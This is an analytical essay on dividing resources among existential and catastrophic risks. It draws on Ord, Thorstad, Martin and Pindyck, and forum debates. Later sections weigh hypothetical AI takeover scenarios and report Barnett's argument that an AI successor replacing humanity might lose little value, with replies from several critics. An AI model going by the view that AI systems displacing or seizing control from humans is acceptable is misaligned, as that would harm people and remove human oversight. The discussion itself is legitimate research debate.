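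| Division of the budget | Overall survival, mild case (0.80 and 0.95) | Overall survival, severe case (0.2 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0.760 | 0.080 |
| All on risk 1 | 0.798 | 0.280 |
| 0.7 on risk 1, 0.3 on risk 2 | 0.797 | 0.3025 |
| Half on each | 0.795 | 0.2925 |
| All on risk 2 | 0.792 | 0.180 |

In the severe case, dividing the money helps because reducing one risk is worth more when humanity is likelier to survive the other. Diminishing returns, the usual reason for dividing money, play no part, since every dollar spent on a risk lowers its probability by the same amount. The table also shows that a poor division can still achieve most of the possible gain, as in the mild case, where splitting the money equally gives up less than a tenth of it.

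Under this rule, a small improvement in a very low chance of survival can be better than a much larger improvement in a higher one. Elga and colleagues compare two catastrophes, where humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. The five-point improvement is better because it multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, while the forty-point improvement only doubles it.

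### What people choose

Few people find this intuitive. Elga and colleagues gave problems of this kind to American adults on an online research platform, and 2,072 of them passed a check that they were following the task. Each played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided an imaginary $100 million among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would change that, and had to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. The researchers constructed 120 problems with known best answers and gave each participant six.

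In the first experiment, 783 people divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured the spread of an allocation by its entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal amounts. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03. Earlier research found a similar habit in people dividing retirement savings among the funds on offer.

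Participants gave more money to the more responsive risks, as they should have, but paid much less attention to the baseline chance of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula with one weight for baseline survival and another for responsiveness. The formula imitates the best allocations when the weights are 3.63 for baseline survival and 2.98 for responsiveness, but the weights that fitted people's answers were 0.97 and 2.39. People therefore gave responsiveness about four-fifths of its ideal weight and baseline survival about a quarter. Mistaking the product for a sum doesn't explain this, because anyone maximising the sum would have put all the money on the most responsive risk, and the answers didn't fit that pattern.

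People might have had difficulty because the wording described how far money would reduce each danger and left them to work out the ratio themselves. A second experiment tried two other wordings. With the first, 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster and how far money would raise it. With the second, another 492 people also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. The risk with the largest factor has the lowest complacency, so the second wording revealed much of the answer.

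Neither version helped. The answers correlated strongly with those from the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90), and the fitted weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. When the problems included the multiplying factor, 59% of people failed the attention check, compared with about a third otherwise, probably because the additional number confused them. The correlations and fitted weights are better evidence than Elga and colleagues' other finding, that average allocations did not differ between the three wordings. The three shares in every problem add up to one, so they average a third under any wording, whatever people choose.

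Elga and colleagues advise against presenting existential-risk programmes one at a time by risk reduction per dollar, even though shoppers compare groceries fairly well by price per ounce. They recommend showing decision-makers several complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on the chance that any catastrophe occurs. The table of mild and severe cases has this form, and readers can pick the best row without multiplying. The advice is sensible, but the experiments did not test it, and someone still has to calculate the effects shown on the labels. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers want the study repeated with policymakers before making stronger recommendations.

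### When the risks are small

Elga posted a summary of the study on the EA Forum, and Vasco Grilo objected to it there. The three disasters in the summary's example had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so before any spending, humanity's chance of surviving all three was 0.02 × 0.09 × 0.43, or less than a tenth of a percent. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%.

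If a funder lowers two risks by Δp₁ and Δp₂, overall survival rises by

s₂ × Δp₁ + s₁ × Δp₂ + Δp₁ × Δp₂.

If neither risk is above 10%, s₁ and s₂ are close to 1, and for modest spending the last term is negligible. The gain is then roughly Δp₁ + Δp₂. Setting diminishing returns aside, Grilo would therefore spend all the money on whichever risk falls by the most percentage points per dollar.

Elga replied with figures for the size of the correction. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small reduction in the larger risk does 10% more for overall survival than an equal reduction in the smaller one. If the 90% were 80%, it would do about 24% more. Elga agreed with Grilo that the difference is modest when every survival probability is above 90%, and noted that Ord had made the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. *A critique of The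 Precipice* disputes a good deal of Ord's chapter on comparing risks but calls the mathematics of how risks combine very solid.

The correction depends only on s₂ ÷ s₁, so it is easy to calculate from published estimates. With the superforecasters' figures for extinction from AI and from nuclear war, an equal reduction is worth 0.3% more against AI. For AI and engineered pathogens, the difference is 2% with the tournament's expert figures and 7% with Ord's. These differences are far smaller than the errors in the estimates, and far smaller than the 5,500-fold gap in cost-effectiveness between AI and pandemics that follows from Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. The correction could change a funder's choice only if the two risks had almost the same Δp, and nobody can estimate Δp to within 7%.

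Grilo's argument assumes that no single risk is much above 10%, which some AI researchers would deny. Someone who accepts Alex Turner's estimate of a one-in-three risk from AI should value a reduction in that risk about 50% more than an equal reduction in a risk close to zero. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what a dollar achieves, but too large to ignore.

Grilo's point also changes what the experiments imply in practice. When the risks are small, neglecting baseline survival, the mistake participants made most clearly, does little harm. Spreading money too evenly could still do significant harm. Suppose two risks are 1% each, and the whole budget would cut the first by 0.5 percentage points or the second by 0.2. Spending everything on the first removes 0.5 points of risk, while an equal split removes 0.35. Outside the laboratory, though, returns usually diminish,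 as Elga and colleagues acknowledge, so a habit of spreading money may serve people better there than it did in the experiment.

### Spending in proportion to risk

Ord argues that if a set of risks are equally tractable, or if we have no idea which is more tractable, the world should ideally fund each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. He calls this the Principle of Proportionality. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord doesn't justify the principle. He credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose article, according to the critique, states it only as a conjecture.

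One way to justify it starts from the earlier formula, in which another dollar lowers a risk's probability by Pᵢ × e ÷ Rᵢ, and assumes that e stays the same however much the world spends. Multiplying by the chance of surviving everything else, which is S ÷ (1 − Pᵢ), gives the gain in overall survival:

S × e × [Pᵢ ÷ (1 − Pᵢ)] ÷ Rᵢ.

In an ideal budget, this gain is the same for every risk, because otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would raise the chance of survival. S is the same for every risk, and so is e if the risks are equally tractable. Spending on each risk must therefore be proportional to the odds of that catastrophe, Pᵢ ÷ (1 − Pᵢ), where Pᵢ is the risk that remains after the spending.

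For small risks, the odds and the probability are nearly the same, so Ord's principle holds almost exactly. If the risk is 10% from AI and 3.3% from engineered pandemics, AI should get 3.2 times as much money as pandemics instead of three times. If the risk from AI were one in three, AI should get about 14 times as much, although its risk would be only ten times as high.

The critique's more serious complaint is that tractability probably differs between risks in ways we can partly foresee. Scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and most of what remains is engineering and regulation. They understand much less about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, which suggests, according to the critique, that we should expect money to achieve less there. If tractability, e, does differ, each risk's share of the budget has to be proportional to the odds multiplied by e. A risk with three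 times the odds of another but a third of its tractability would then get the same share.

### Background risk

Because the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied together, work on one risk loses value in proportion to the chance that another destroys humanity first. This loss is usually small within a single century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that it becomes severe if the other dangers recur in every later century, because they then shorten the future that the work is meant to save.

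His example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation for biosecurity, in which humanity lasts about 10,000 more centuries if it escapes biological extinction. If the total risk from all sources is r in every century, humanity can expect only (1 − r) ÷ r further centuries. That is 99 centuries at r = 1%. At r = 20%, roughly what Ord and several others have estimated for this century, it is four, so much less is at stake in preventing biological extinction than the calculation implies.

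Thorstad then recalculates the cost of saving a life-year. Here are the results for the estimate of biological risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks and wars, for which their own range was $18 to $50:

| Total risk per century | Biological risk falls by 1% in every century | Biological risk falls by 1% in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
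| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The right-hand column is the fairer one, since the $250 billion in the calculation pays for a single century of protection. Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health programmes. Biosecurity costs more than that in both rows of the right-hand column, and at least 350 times as much when total risk is 20%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that risk stays constant for ever. If this century is unusually dangerous and later ones are safe, most of the lost centuries are restored to the estimate.

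Background risk is a strong objection to the claim that existential-risk work always beats global health, but it hardly affects the choice among existential risks. In Thorstad's model, a programme that lowers this century's total risk by x adds

10¹² × x ÷ r

life-years in expectation, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in a century with 10 billion people. The same r applies whether the programme works on AI, pandemics or asteroids. It divides the value of all three, and when a funder compares them it cancels, just as V does. (Thorstad assumes that two catastrophes never strike in the same century, so in this model risks add and even the product's mild preference for the larger risk disappears.)

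The EA Forum post *Existential risk* reports an interview in which Ord argued that reducing existential risk is worthwhile whether the total risk is high or low. If it is low, the future is long and valuable. If it is high, people have probably neglected it, so extra work should reduce it by more. This fits Thorstad's formula if x rises with r. For example, if every risk doubles and a programme still removes 1% of the risk it targets, x and r both double and the gain stays the same. But the risks may not all rise together. If only one is high, it raises r for every programme but raises x only for programmes that target it.

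Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 1% per century and all other risks together at another 1%, then raises the AI figure to 20%. Total risk goes from 2% to 21%. An asteroid programme that lowers the chance of an impact by the same amount as before is now worth less than a tenth of what it was, because the future it protects is now expected to be much shorter. A programme that removes 1% of this century's AI risk is worth nearly twice as much as before, because AI has gone from half of the total risk to about 95% of it. The asteroid programme could therefore fall behind a health programme that it used to beat, even without any new evidence about asteroids.

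## When a society must decide which catastrophes to prevent

A foundation can spend its whole budget on asteroids or pandemics without making the world noticeably poorer, but a government that tried to prevent pandemics, climate disasters and terrorism all at once might have to raise taxes so far that everyone's standard of living fell. Each new programme would then take money from people whom the earlier ones had already made poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, work out what a society should do in that position. Each catastrophe in their model destroys part of consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, but is not existential, because humanity carries on with the rest.

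### What a society would pay

Willingness to pay is the largest fraction of consumption that a society would permanently give up to avert a catastrophe. The cost is the fraction it would actually have to give up, like a permanent tax. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends averting a catastrophe whenever willingness to pay exceeds the cost. This rule works well for a single project such as a dam, but it can fail when a society is considering several large projects.

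Martin and Pindyck show why with an example that has two periods, today and the future. Consumption is 1 in each period if nothing goes wrong. Two catastrophes are certain to strike in the future unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so the two together would leave a quarter. Consumption C gives people welfare of −1/C, which is negative, but only comparisons matter. Under this formula, losing a given amount hurts more the poorer people are. Economists call the strength of this effect risk aversion, written η, which is 2 here.

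Before counting any costs, total welfare over the two periods is

- −1 − 4 = −5 if society averts neither catastrophe,
- −1 − 2 = −3 if it averts one,
- −1 − 1 = −2 if it averts both.

Giving up a fraction w of consumption in both periods divides these numbers by 1 − w. The most that society would give up to avert one catastrophe is therefore the w that solves −3 ÷ (1 − w) = −5, which is 40%. The most it would give up to avert both is the w that solves −2 ÷ (1 − w) = −5, which is 60%, less than the 80% obtained by adding the separate amounts. After giving up 40% to avert the first, society would give up only another 20 points, a third of its remaining consumption, to avert the second.

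Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the ordinary test, because averting one catastrophe alone is worth 40% of consumption. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither catastrophe, −3 ÷ 0.65 = −4.62 if it averts one, and −2 ÷ 0.65² = −4.73 if it averts both. Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting exactly one is best. After the first project, the second would cost 35% of the remaining consumption but be worth only 33%. Society should therefore let the other catastrophe happen, even though it will halve future consumption.

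### Why the worst catastrophe need not come first

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random, any number of times, and each reduces consumption permanently. Let wᵢ be the willingness to pay to avert catastrophe i and τᵢ the cost. When η is 2, the benefit and the cost in terms of welfare are

Bᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 − wᵢ) − 1 and Kᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 − τᵢ) − 1.

(For other values of η above 1, raise 1 − wᵢ and 1 − τᵢ to the power η − 1 first.) Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score, where the score is

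(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) ÷ (the product of the 1 + Kᵢ).

Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". When η is 2, a score of 1.33 means the policy is as good as making everyone a third richer at no cost.

Take three catastrophes. Society would pay half its consumption to avert the first, which would cost a third. It would pay three-eighths to avert either of the others, which would cost a fifth each. The scores are:

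| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

A government that dealt with the worst catastrophe first would avert the first and then the second, reaching a score of 1.39, and stop there because adding the third would lower the score. It would miss the best policy, which is to avert the second and third and leave the first alone. Averting those two costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than the 33% for the first, but their combined benefit is 1.2 compared with 1. To be sure of finding the best set, a government has to compare every combination, and with seven catastrophes there are 128.

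The example assumes that society averts a catastrophe completely or not at all. Most real programmes only make a catastrophe less likely, and Martin and Pindyck also cover that case. They assume that reducing a risk in two steps costs the same as doing it in one. Under their method, society should avert the second and third catastrophes completely and remove about 27% of the risk of the first. A simple ranking then works again, by Bᵢ ÷ log(1 + Kᵢ). Society goes down the list until this ratio is no higher than one plus the total benefit already gained, so the threshold rises with each project.

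How fast the standard rises depends on η. If η is 1, the ordinary test is correct and society can judge each project separately. If η is high enough, society should avert only one catastrophe. Economists mostly use values between 2 and 5. Small projects can make one another less worthwhile if there are enough of them. Suppose there are a great many small catastrophes, each costing 1.5% of consumption to avert, and society would pay 2% to avert any one of them. It should then avert about 17 if η is 2, nine if η is 3, and six if η is 4.

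### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven threats, using rough figures. One is a "mega-virus", a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, whose deaths they convert into an equivalent loss of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Average number per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
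| Mega-virus | 2 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% (avert) | 30.9% (avert) |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% (avert) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% (avert) | 14.1% (avert) |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% (avert) | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% (avert) | 9.6% (avert) |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% (avert) | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test whether risk aversion (η) is 2 or 4, but society should avert only five of them if η is 2 and four if it is 4. The climate catastrophe joins the best set as η rises because it is rare and severe, and more risk-averse people care most about severe losses. The best set also varies with how much people discount the future, but it includes the mega-virus for every combination of risk aversion and discounting that the paper charts.

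Choosing the wrong set does less harm here than in the three-catastrophe example. With the table's figures and η at 2, carrying out the best five projects is as good as raising everyone's consumption by about 28%, compared with about 27% for all seven. If η is 4, averting all seven catastrophes instead of the best four wastes the equivalent of 2% of consumption. That is a lot of money for a country, but errors in the inputs could easily matter more.

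For nuclear terrorism, one author put the chance of an attack on the United States at about 50% in ten years, and others put it around 5%. Martin and Pindyck take roughly the average. If they had used the lower figure, willingness to pay with η at 2 would have been about 1% instead of 8.6%, and averting nuclear terrorism would not have been worth its cost of 3%. Their cost for stopping a mega-virus is a "best guess", because they knew of no estimates, and their cost for averting a climate catastrophe is twice the estimated cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol. They call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative. Their list also omits nuclear war, asteroids and AI, so the calculation cannot rank the main existential risks.

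### Catastrophes that kill

A pandemic does most of its damage by killing people, and the survivors may be no poorer. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) compares deaths with lost consumption by using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Someone who would pay $1,000 to lower that risk by one in 10,000 values a statistical life at $10 million. Most studies find a value between three and ten times a person's lifetime consumption, and the paper uses seven. With η at 2, a plague that kills 5% of people at random is then as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

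The paper compares a mega-virus with nuclear terrorism, assuming that averting either would cost 5% of consumption. If η is 2, society would pay 27% to avert the virus, 15% to avert the terrorism and 36% to avert both, and it should avert both. If η is 4, society would still pay 6.3% to avert nuclear terrorism alone, but averting it as well as the virus adds almost nothing to welfare (−7.55 for both, −7.56 for the virus alone). If η is 4 and a life is worth only three times lifetime consumption, the best policy is to avert only nuclear terrorism. The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds once some catastrophes kill, so a government has to calculate welfare under each possible policy directly.

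*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) compares pandemics with severe economic contractions. In its low-risk case, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, and a contraction strikes every 13 years on average and destroys about 12% of consumption. With η at 3, society would pay around 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics and 23% to eliminate contractions. In the high-risk case, it would pay 18% and 31%. Even 5% to 10% of American consumption came to about $1 trillion a year in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. Willingness to pay is the most a society should spend, though, and prevention could cost far less.

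These results depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that a figure based on small individual risks will overstate what society would pay to save a huge number of lives. Using a multiple of three instead of seven cuts the willingness to pay to avert pandemics roughly in half.

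### Why background risk has the opposite effect here

If only one catastrophe threatened the society in the two-period example, welfare would be −3 without prevention and −2 with it, and society would pay a third of its consumption to avert it. Because society faces a second catastrophe too, it would pay 40% to avert just one of them. The effect can be large. With η at 3, the threat of economic contractions accounts for about 40% of what society would pay to avoid pandemics in the low-risk case. When the threat is extinction, background risk instead makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable.

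The difference is whether anyone survives the other catastrophe. In the two-period example, if the second catastrophe strikes, averting the first raises future consumption from a quarter to a half and welfare from −4 to −2, a gain of 2. If the second never strikes, averting the first raises consumption from a half to 1 and welfare from −2 to −1, a gain of 1. The gain is larger when the second catastrophe strikes because extra consumption adds more to the welfare of poorer people. But if the second catastrophe is extinction, averting the first gains nothing when the second strikes, because nobody is left to benefit.

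Background risk has two opposing effects even among survivors, because it can leave them poorer. A catastrophe that halves consumption then destroys a smaller amount, but people value each unit of it more. The second effect is stronger only if η is above 1, and at exactly 1 the two cancel. The model also can't treat extinction as a 100% loss of consumption. With η above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so society would give up almost everything to avert even a tiny chance of extinction, and the problem of infinite stakes would return.

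Individuals facing their own deaths are closer to the extinction case. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that, under reasonable assumptions, other risks of dying lower what a person will pay to reduce a particular one. This effect can be substantial if the other risks are large, but is negligible if they are small, as extinction risks are. The "dead anyway" effect, as economists call it, works in the opposite direction. Someone who will probably die whatever happens has little reason to save money, and a society that expected to go extinct might spend more freely on prevention for the same reason.

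The advice to avert one catastrophe and accept another does not apply directly to extinction risks. Averting a catastrophe that would only reduce consumption makes people richer and the next catastrophe less urgent, but averting one that would end humanity makes it more worthwhile to avert the next. The reasoning about costs still applies, because each tax makes the next harder to bear, whatever the money is for.

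### National budgets and small ones

This matters only when prevention takes a noticeable share of consumption. A foundation with $10 million changes other people's consumption too little to affect its choice. It can rank projects by the good each does per dollar, and Martin and Pindyck's analysis does not change that ranking.

Governments sometimes do spend on the larger scale. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. Jones's calculations support spending of a similar size on AI. If a country gave up 5% of its consumption for AI safety and η is 2, each remaining dollar of consumption would be worth about 11% more, because 1 ÷ 0.95² is 1.11. Every other programme would then have to do about 11% more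 good per dollar to be worth funding. This higher threshold would apply equally to pandemics, asteroids and hospitals, so it might shorten the list of programmes a government should fund, but it would not change the order of the small ones. The order can change when single programmes each take several percent of consumption.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, want governments to use cost-benefit analysis to guide their policy on catastrophes, partly because the argument from the value of the whole future would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. This is a reasonable proposal, provided that a government assesses its largest programmes together. Otherwise, an agency that studies only pandemics and another that studies only AI could each recommend a project that passes the cost-benefit test, even if the country would be better off paying for only one of them.

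## Whether every existential catastrophe loses the same amount

The loss from human extinction depends partly on who or what comes afterwards. A plague that killed every human would leave chimpanzees alive, while an AI system that did so might go on to build a civilisation of its own. The case for treating V as equal leaves out such differences. So does Alexandrie and Eden's long-term value ratio, which allows for recovery from lesser disasters but equals 1 for every extinction.

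Let V now stand for the value of the whole future, and L for the share of it that a catastrophe destroys. A programme is then worth Δp × L × V, and comparing two of them gives

(Δp₁ × L₁ × V) ÷ (Δp₂ × L₂ × V) = (Δp₁ ÷ Δp₂) × (L₁ ÷ L₂).

V still cancels, but L does not. L is usually between 0 and 1, but it is above 1 if the aftermath is worse than nothing, as it might be under a permanent tyranny in which most lives are miserable.

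### Whether intelligence would evolve again

Greaves takes "humanity" in a definition of existential catastrophe to mean all intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Little might then be lost if humans went extinct and another species with similar minds took our place. In a 2024 commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo calculated how likely such a replacement would be after a repeat of the impact that helped kill off the dinosaurs.

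The impact happened 66 million years ago. Grilo assumes that, if nothing else went wrong, a new intelligent species would take 66 million years to evolve on average, and that another mass extinction would strike every 66 million years on average. Either is then equally likely to come first, so Grilo doubles the expected wait to 132 million years. The Earth is assumed to stay habitable for another billion. If the wait follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of success in the next million years is the same however long one has already waited, the chance that no intelligent species appears in time is

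e^(−1,000 ÷ 132) ≈ 0.05%.

Grilo also expects other intelligent species to be roughly as good as humans. L would then be about 0.0005, so an impact certain to kill everyone would destroy only about 0.05% of the future's expected value. Grilo estimates the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, so on these figures AI is practically the only existential risk left.

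The doubling is a mistake, though a cautious one. An exponential wait has no memory, so an interruption cannot set it back, and without the doubling the answer would be about one in four million. The other inputs deserve more suspicion. The figure of 66 million years comes from a single case and is open to the observer selection effect, because even if the true average were ten billion years, anyone who looked back would be on one of the few planets with a short wait. The Earth may also become too hot for large animals well before a billion years are up. The chance that intelligence never returns is very sensitive to both numbers:

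| Average wait for intelligence | 1 billion years available | 500 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million years | 0.05% | 2.3% | 47% |
| 1 billion years | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 10 billion years | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Someone who thinks Grilo's inputs are 90% likely to be right, and assigns the other 10% to an average wait of ten billion years, should put the chance that intelligence never returns at about 9%. That is nearly 180 times Grilo's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the inputs are wrong. When applied to milder cases, the formula also gives more confidence than any argument from biology can support. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago. If a plague killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees, and the average wait were six million years, the formula would put the chance that intelligence never returned at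 about 10⁻⁷².

Biologists disagree about how repeatable human intelligence is. *Children of time*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, observes that complex brains, tool use, socially transmitted behaviour and high general intelligence all appeared on Earth within roughly the last 102 million years. It attributes this clustering to exponential growth in the variety of living things. If that is right, human-like intelligence looks less like a fluke, and the animals that survived us would already have many of its preconditions. The Conversation's *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life* argues the opposite. It reasons that if intelligence requires seven unlikely innovations, including the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells and intelligence itself, and each has a 10% chance of evolving, the chance of getting all seven is one in ten million.

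That figure is for a planet starting from nothing. If a catastrophe killed only humans, the first six innovations would remain, and on the same assumption the chance of getting the seventh again would be 10%. L would then be 0.9, far above Grilo's 0.0005 but noticeably below 1. A new species might also find that we had burned the accessible coal and oil and scattered the phosphate, and it might care about quite different things.

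The damage to other species matters for ranking risks. Hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, whereas an engineered virus would probably affect few species besides ours. The possibility that intelligence would evolve again is therefore a reason to give asteroids, and perhaps nuclear winter, more weight relative to pandemics. The adjustment is small unless one is very confident that intelligence would return. If it had an even chance of returning after a pandemic and one chance in ten after an asteroid, the values of L would be 0.5 and 0.9, and the relative weight on asteroids would rise by a factor of 1.8.

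The case for reducing AI risk gains more, because a hostile AI system that took control of the Earth would probably keep it. Grilo accepts that no later species would then have much chance of controlling the future. L for such a takeover would therefore be close to 1, unless the AI system's own future had some value.

### An AI successor

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI development, thinks a future with AIs but no humans might be worth a great deal. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) points out that Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" is about losing the whole future of intelligent life. An asteroid might cause that loss, but AI systems able to destroy humanity would presumably still be running afterwards and could go on to settle other stars. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion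 people who died, but one cannot simply multiply its probability by 10²³ future lives, because the future might contain just as many lives without us.

Barnett gives a longer version of the argument in *The standard case for delaying AI*. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has no reason to prefer humans as such. To show that an AI takeover would destroy most of the future's value, a utilitarian needs a further premise, such as that AI systems would not be conscious or would pursue things that matter less. Barnett does not deny that somebody could defend such a premise, but says that people who want to delay AI rarely do. He suspects that many of them are really attached to the human species for its own sake.

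Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that, for a utilitarian who cares about the long run, work to align AI with human preferences is plausibly neutral. One reason is that unaligned AIs might be conscious. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have arisen more than once. Leading theories also explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which a computer could share. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might feel satisfaction at making them. The other reason is that humans are not devoted to filling the universe with happy lives. Most would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with data centres full of contented minds.

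Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied that he disagreed about where the value would come from. He expects most of the value in a large future to come from agents who deliberately set out to create good lives, and very little to come as a by-product of economic activity. It therefore matters a great deal what those agents choose to create. Two agents might both try to maximise good experiences, yet disagree so much about which experiences are good that one would consider the other's efforts only a hundredth as valuable as its own for the same amount of computing. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own view of what is good than AI systems would.

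Rohin Shah made a similar reply using numbers. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. Your values then have a weight of one in a thousand in a future under human control, and an expected weight of one in a million in a future controlled by an AI system whose values are drawn at random from the million. On this toy model, the AI-controlled future is worth a thousandth as much to you as the human one. The result depends mostly on the assumption of a random draw, which Barnett rejects because AI systems learn from human writing and would probably pick up human ideas about what matters. He also asks whether Shah should be equally alarmed by the next generation of humans, since nobody knows their values either. Shah answered that he shares far more background with them than with an AI system.

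Neither side has much evidence about what a system that had seized power would want, but this uncertainty does not make L small. Suppose a successor has a 50% chance of being conscious and using the universe exactly as well as people would, and otherwise creates nothing of value. Its future is then worth half of ours in expectation, so L is 0.5. For L to fall to 0.01 in this way, one would have to be 99% sure that the successor would do as well as humanity. Barnett can reach a lower number only by giving weight to the possibility, which he accepts, that AI systems would do better than we would.

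In the discussion of Barnett's 2026 essay, David Denkenberger objected that the two futures are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same value, and that at this scale even a tiny difference is worth more than eight billion lives. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans eventually lose control anyway, prevention adds only a few years or centuries of human rule, which is negligible on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger also thought eventual loss of control quite likely, but said that even a small chance of lasting control would keep the stakes enormous.

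Both points fit into one formula. Let f be the value of the AI successor's future as a fraction of a human one, and q the chance that humans keep control for good if they avoid a takeover now. Ignoring the years gained by delay,

L = q × (1 − f).

With Greenblatt's hundredfold difference, f is 0.01, so L is 0.99 if human control is certain to last and about 0.01 if it has only a 1% chance of lasting. Denkenberger is therefore right that the stakes remain large compared with the present population. But for someone choosing between AI and pandemics, a hundredfold cut in L matters as much as a hundredfold cut in Δp.

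An AI catastrophe also need not leave a successor. Toby Tremlett pointed out in the same discussion that someone might use AI to design a pathogen before AI systems could maintain themselves. If it killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop running. L would then be the same as for any other pandemic.

### Whether someone else would use the space

In Barnett's argument, AI systems take humanity's place, but aliens might also do so. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* observes that an existential catastrophe could then be much less bad than its name suggests, because its badness depends partly on which other moral agents exist or will exist.

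In *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources*, Riché tries to estimate how much of the loss other spacefaring civilisations would make good. If they are common enough, they would eventually reach most of the stars and galaxies that our descendants might otherwise have settled. Riché's best guess is that they would recover 84% of these resources, and the more cautious estimate is 64%.

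Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, an unusual way of making decisions. Someone using it considers what an action brings about, as in causal decision theory, but also what the choice indicates about the choices of others who think the same way, including any exact copies of that person in distant parts of a very large universe. Up to a point, a universe with more civilisations contains more copies, so an evidential decision-maker gives extra weight to the possibility of a crowded universe. A causal decision-maker gives most weight to universes in which humanity is alone, because our descendants could settle the most space there. Riché finds that the hypothesis mostly fails for the causal decision-maker.

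Riché's wider claim, the existence neutrality hypothesis, is that little would be lost if humanity never spread into space. For that to be true, other civilisations must also do about as much good with the space as we would. If they recover 84% of that space and create 90% as much value from each part, they replace 0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 76% of the value we would have created, so L for human extinction is about 0.24.

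This would cut the value of preventing an asteroid impact, a pandemic or a nuclear war by the same factor, so it would not change the order of those three, but it would raise AI above them. An AI system that killed everyone and then spread through space would take up space that other civilisations could have used. If it created nothing of value there, L would stay close to 1, about four times as high as for a pandemic. But nobody has observed another civilisation, and the 84% comes from models of how often they arise and how fast they spread. That figure is too speculative to rely on heavily, and a factor of four is small compared with the differences in Δp.

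### If only people alive now count

All these adjustments concern the distant future. Someone who cares only about people now alive can ignore them, since human extinction today would kill the same eight billion people whatever its cause. For that person, the loss depends partly on timing. By 2090 most of today's adults will have died, and a catastrophe then would take fewer years of life from those still living. A risk concentrated in the next decade therefore counts for more than an equally probable one spread over the century.

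The other is how many people die in disasters that fall short of extinction. On the long view, a war that kills a fifth of humanity may cost almost nothing if the survivors recover. On the present-person view it is a fifth as bad as extinction. The superforecasters' medians for extinction and for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity show how much this can matter. Let x be the average share of people killed when such a catastrophe stops short of extinction. The expected share of humanity killed is then

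- AI: 0.38% + (2.13% − 0.38%) × x
- nuclear war: 0.074% + (4% − 0.074%) × x

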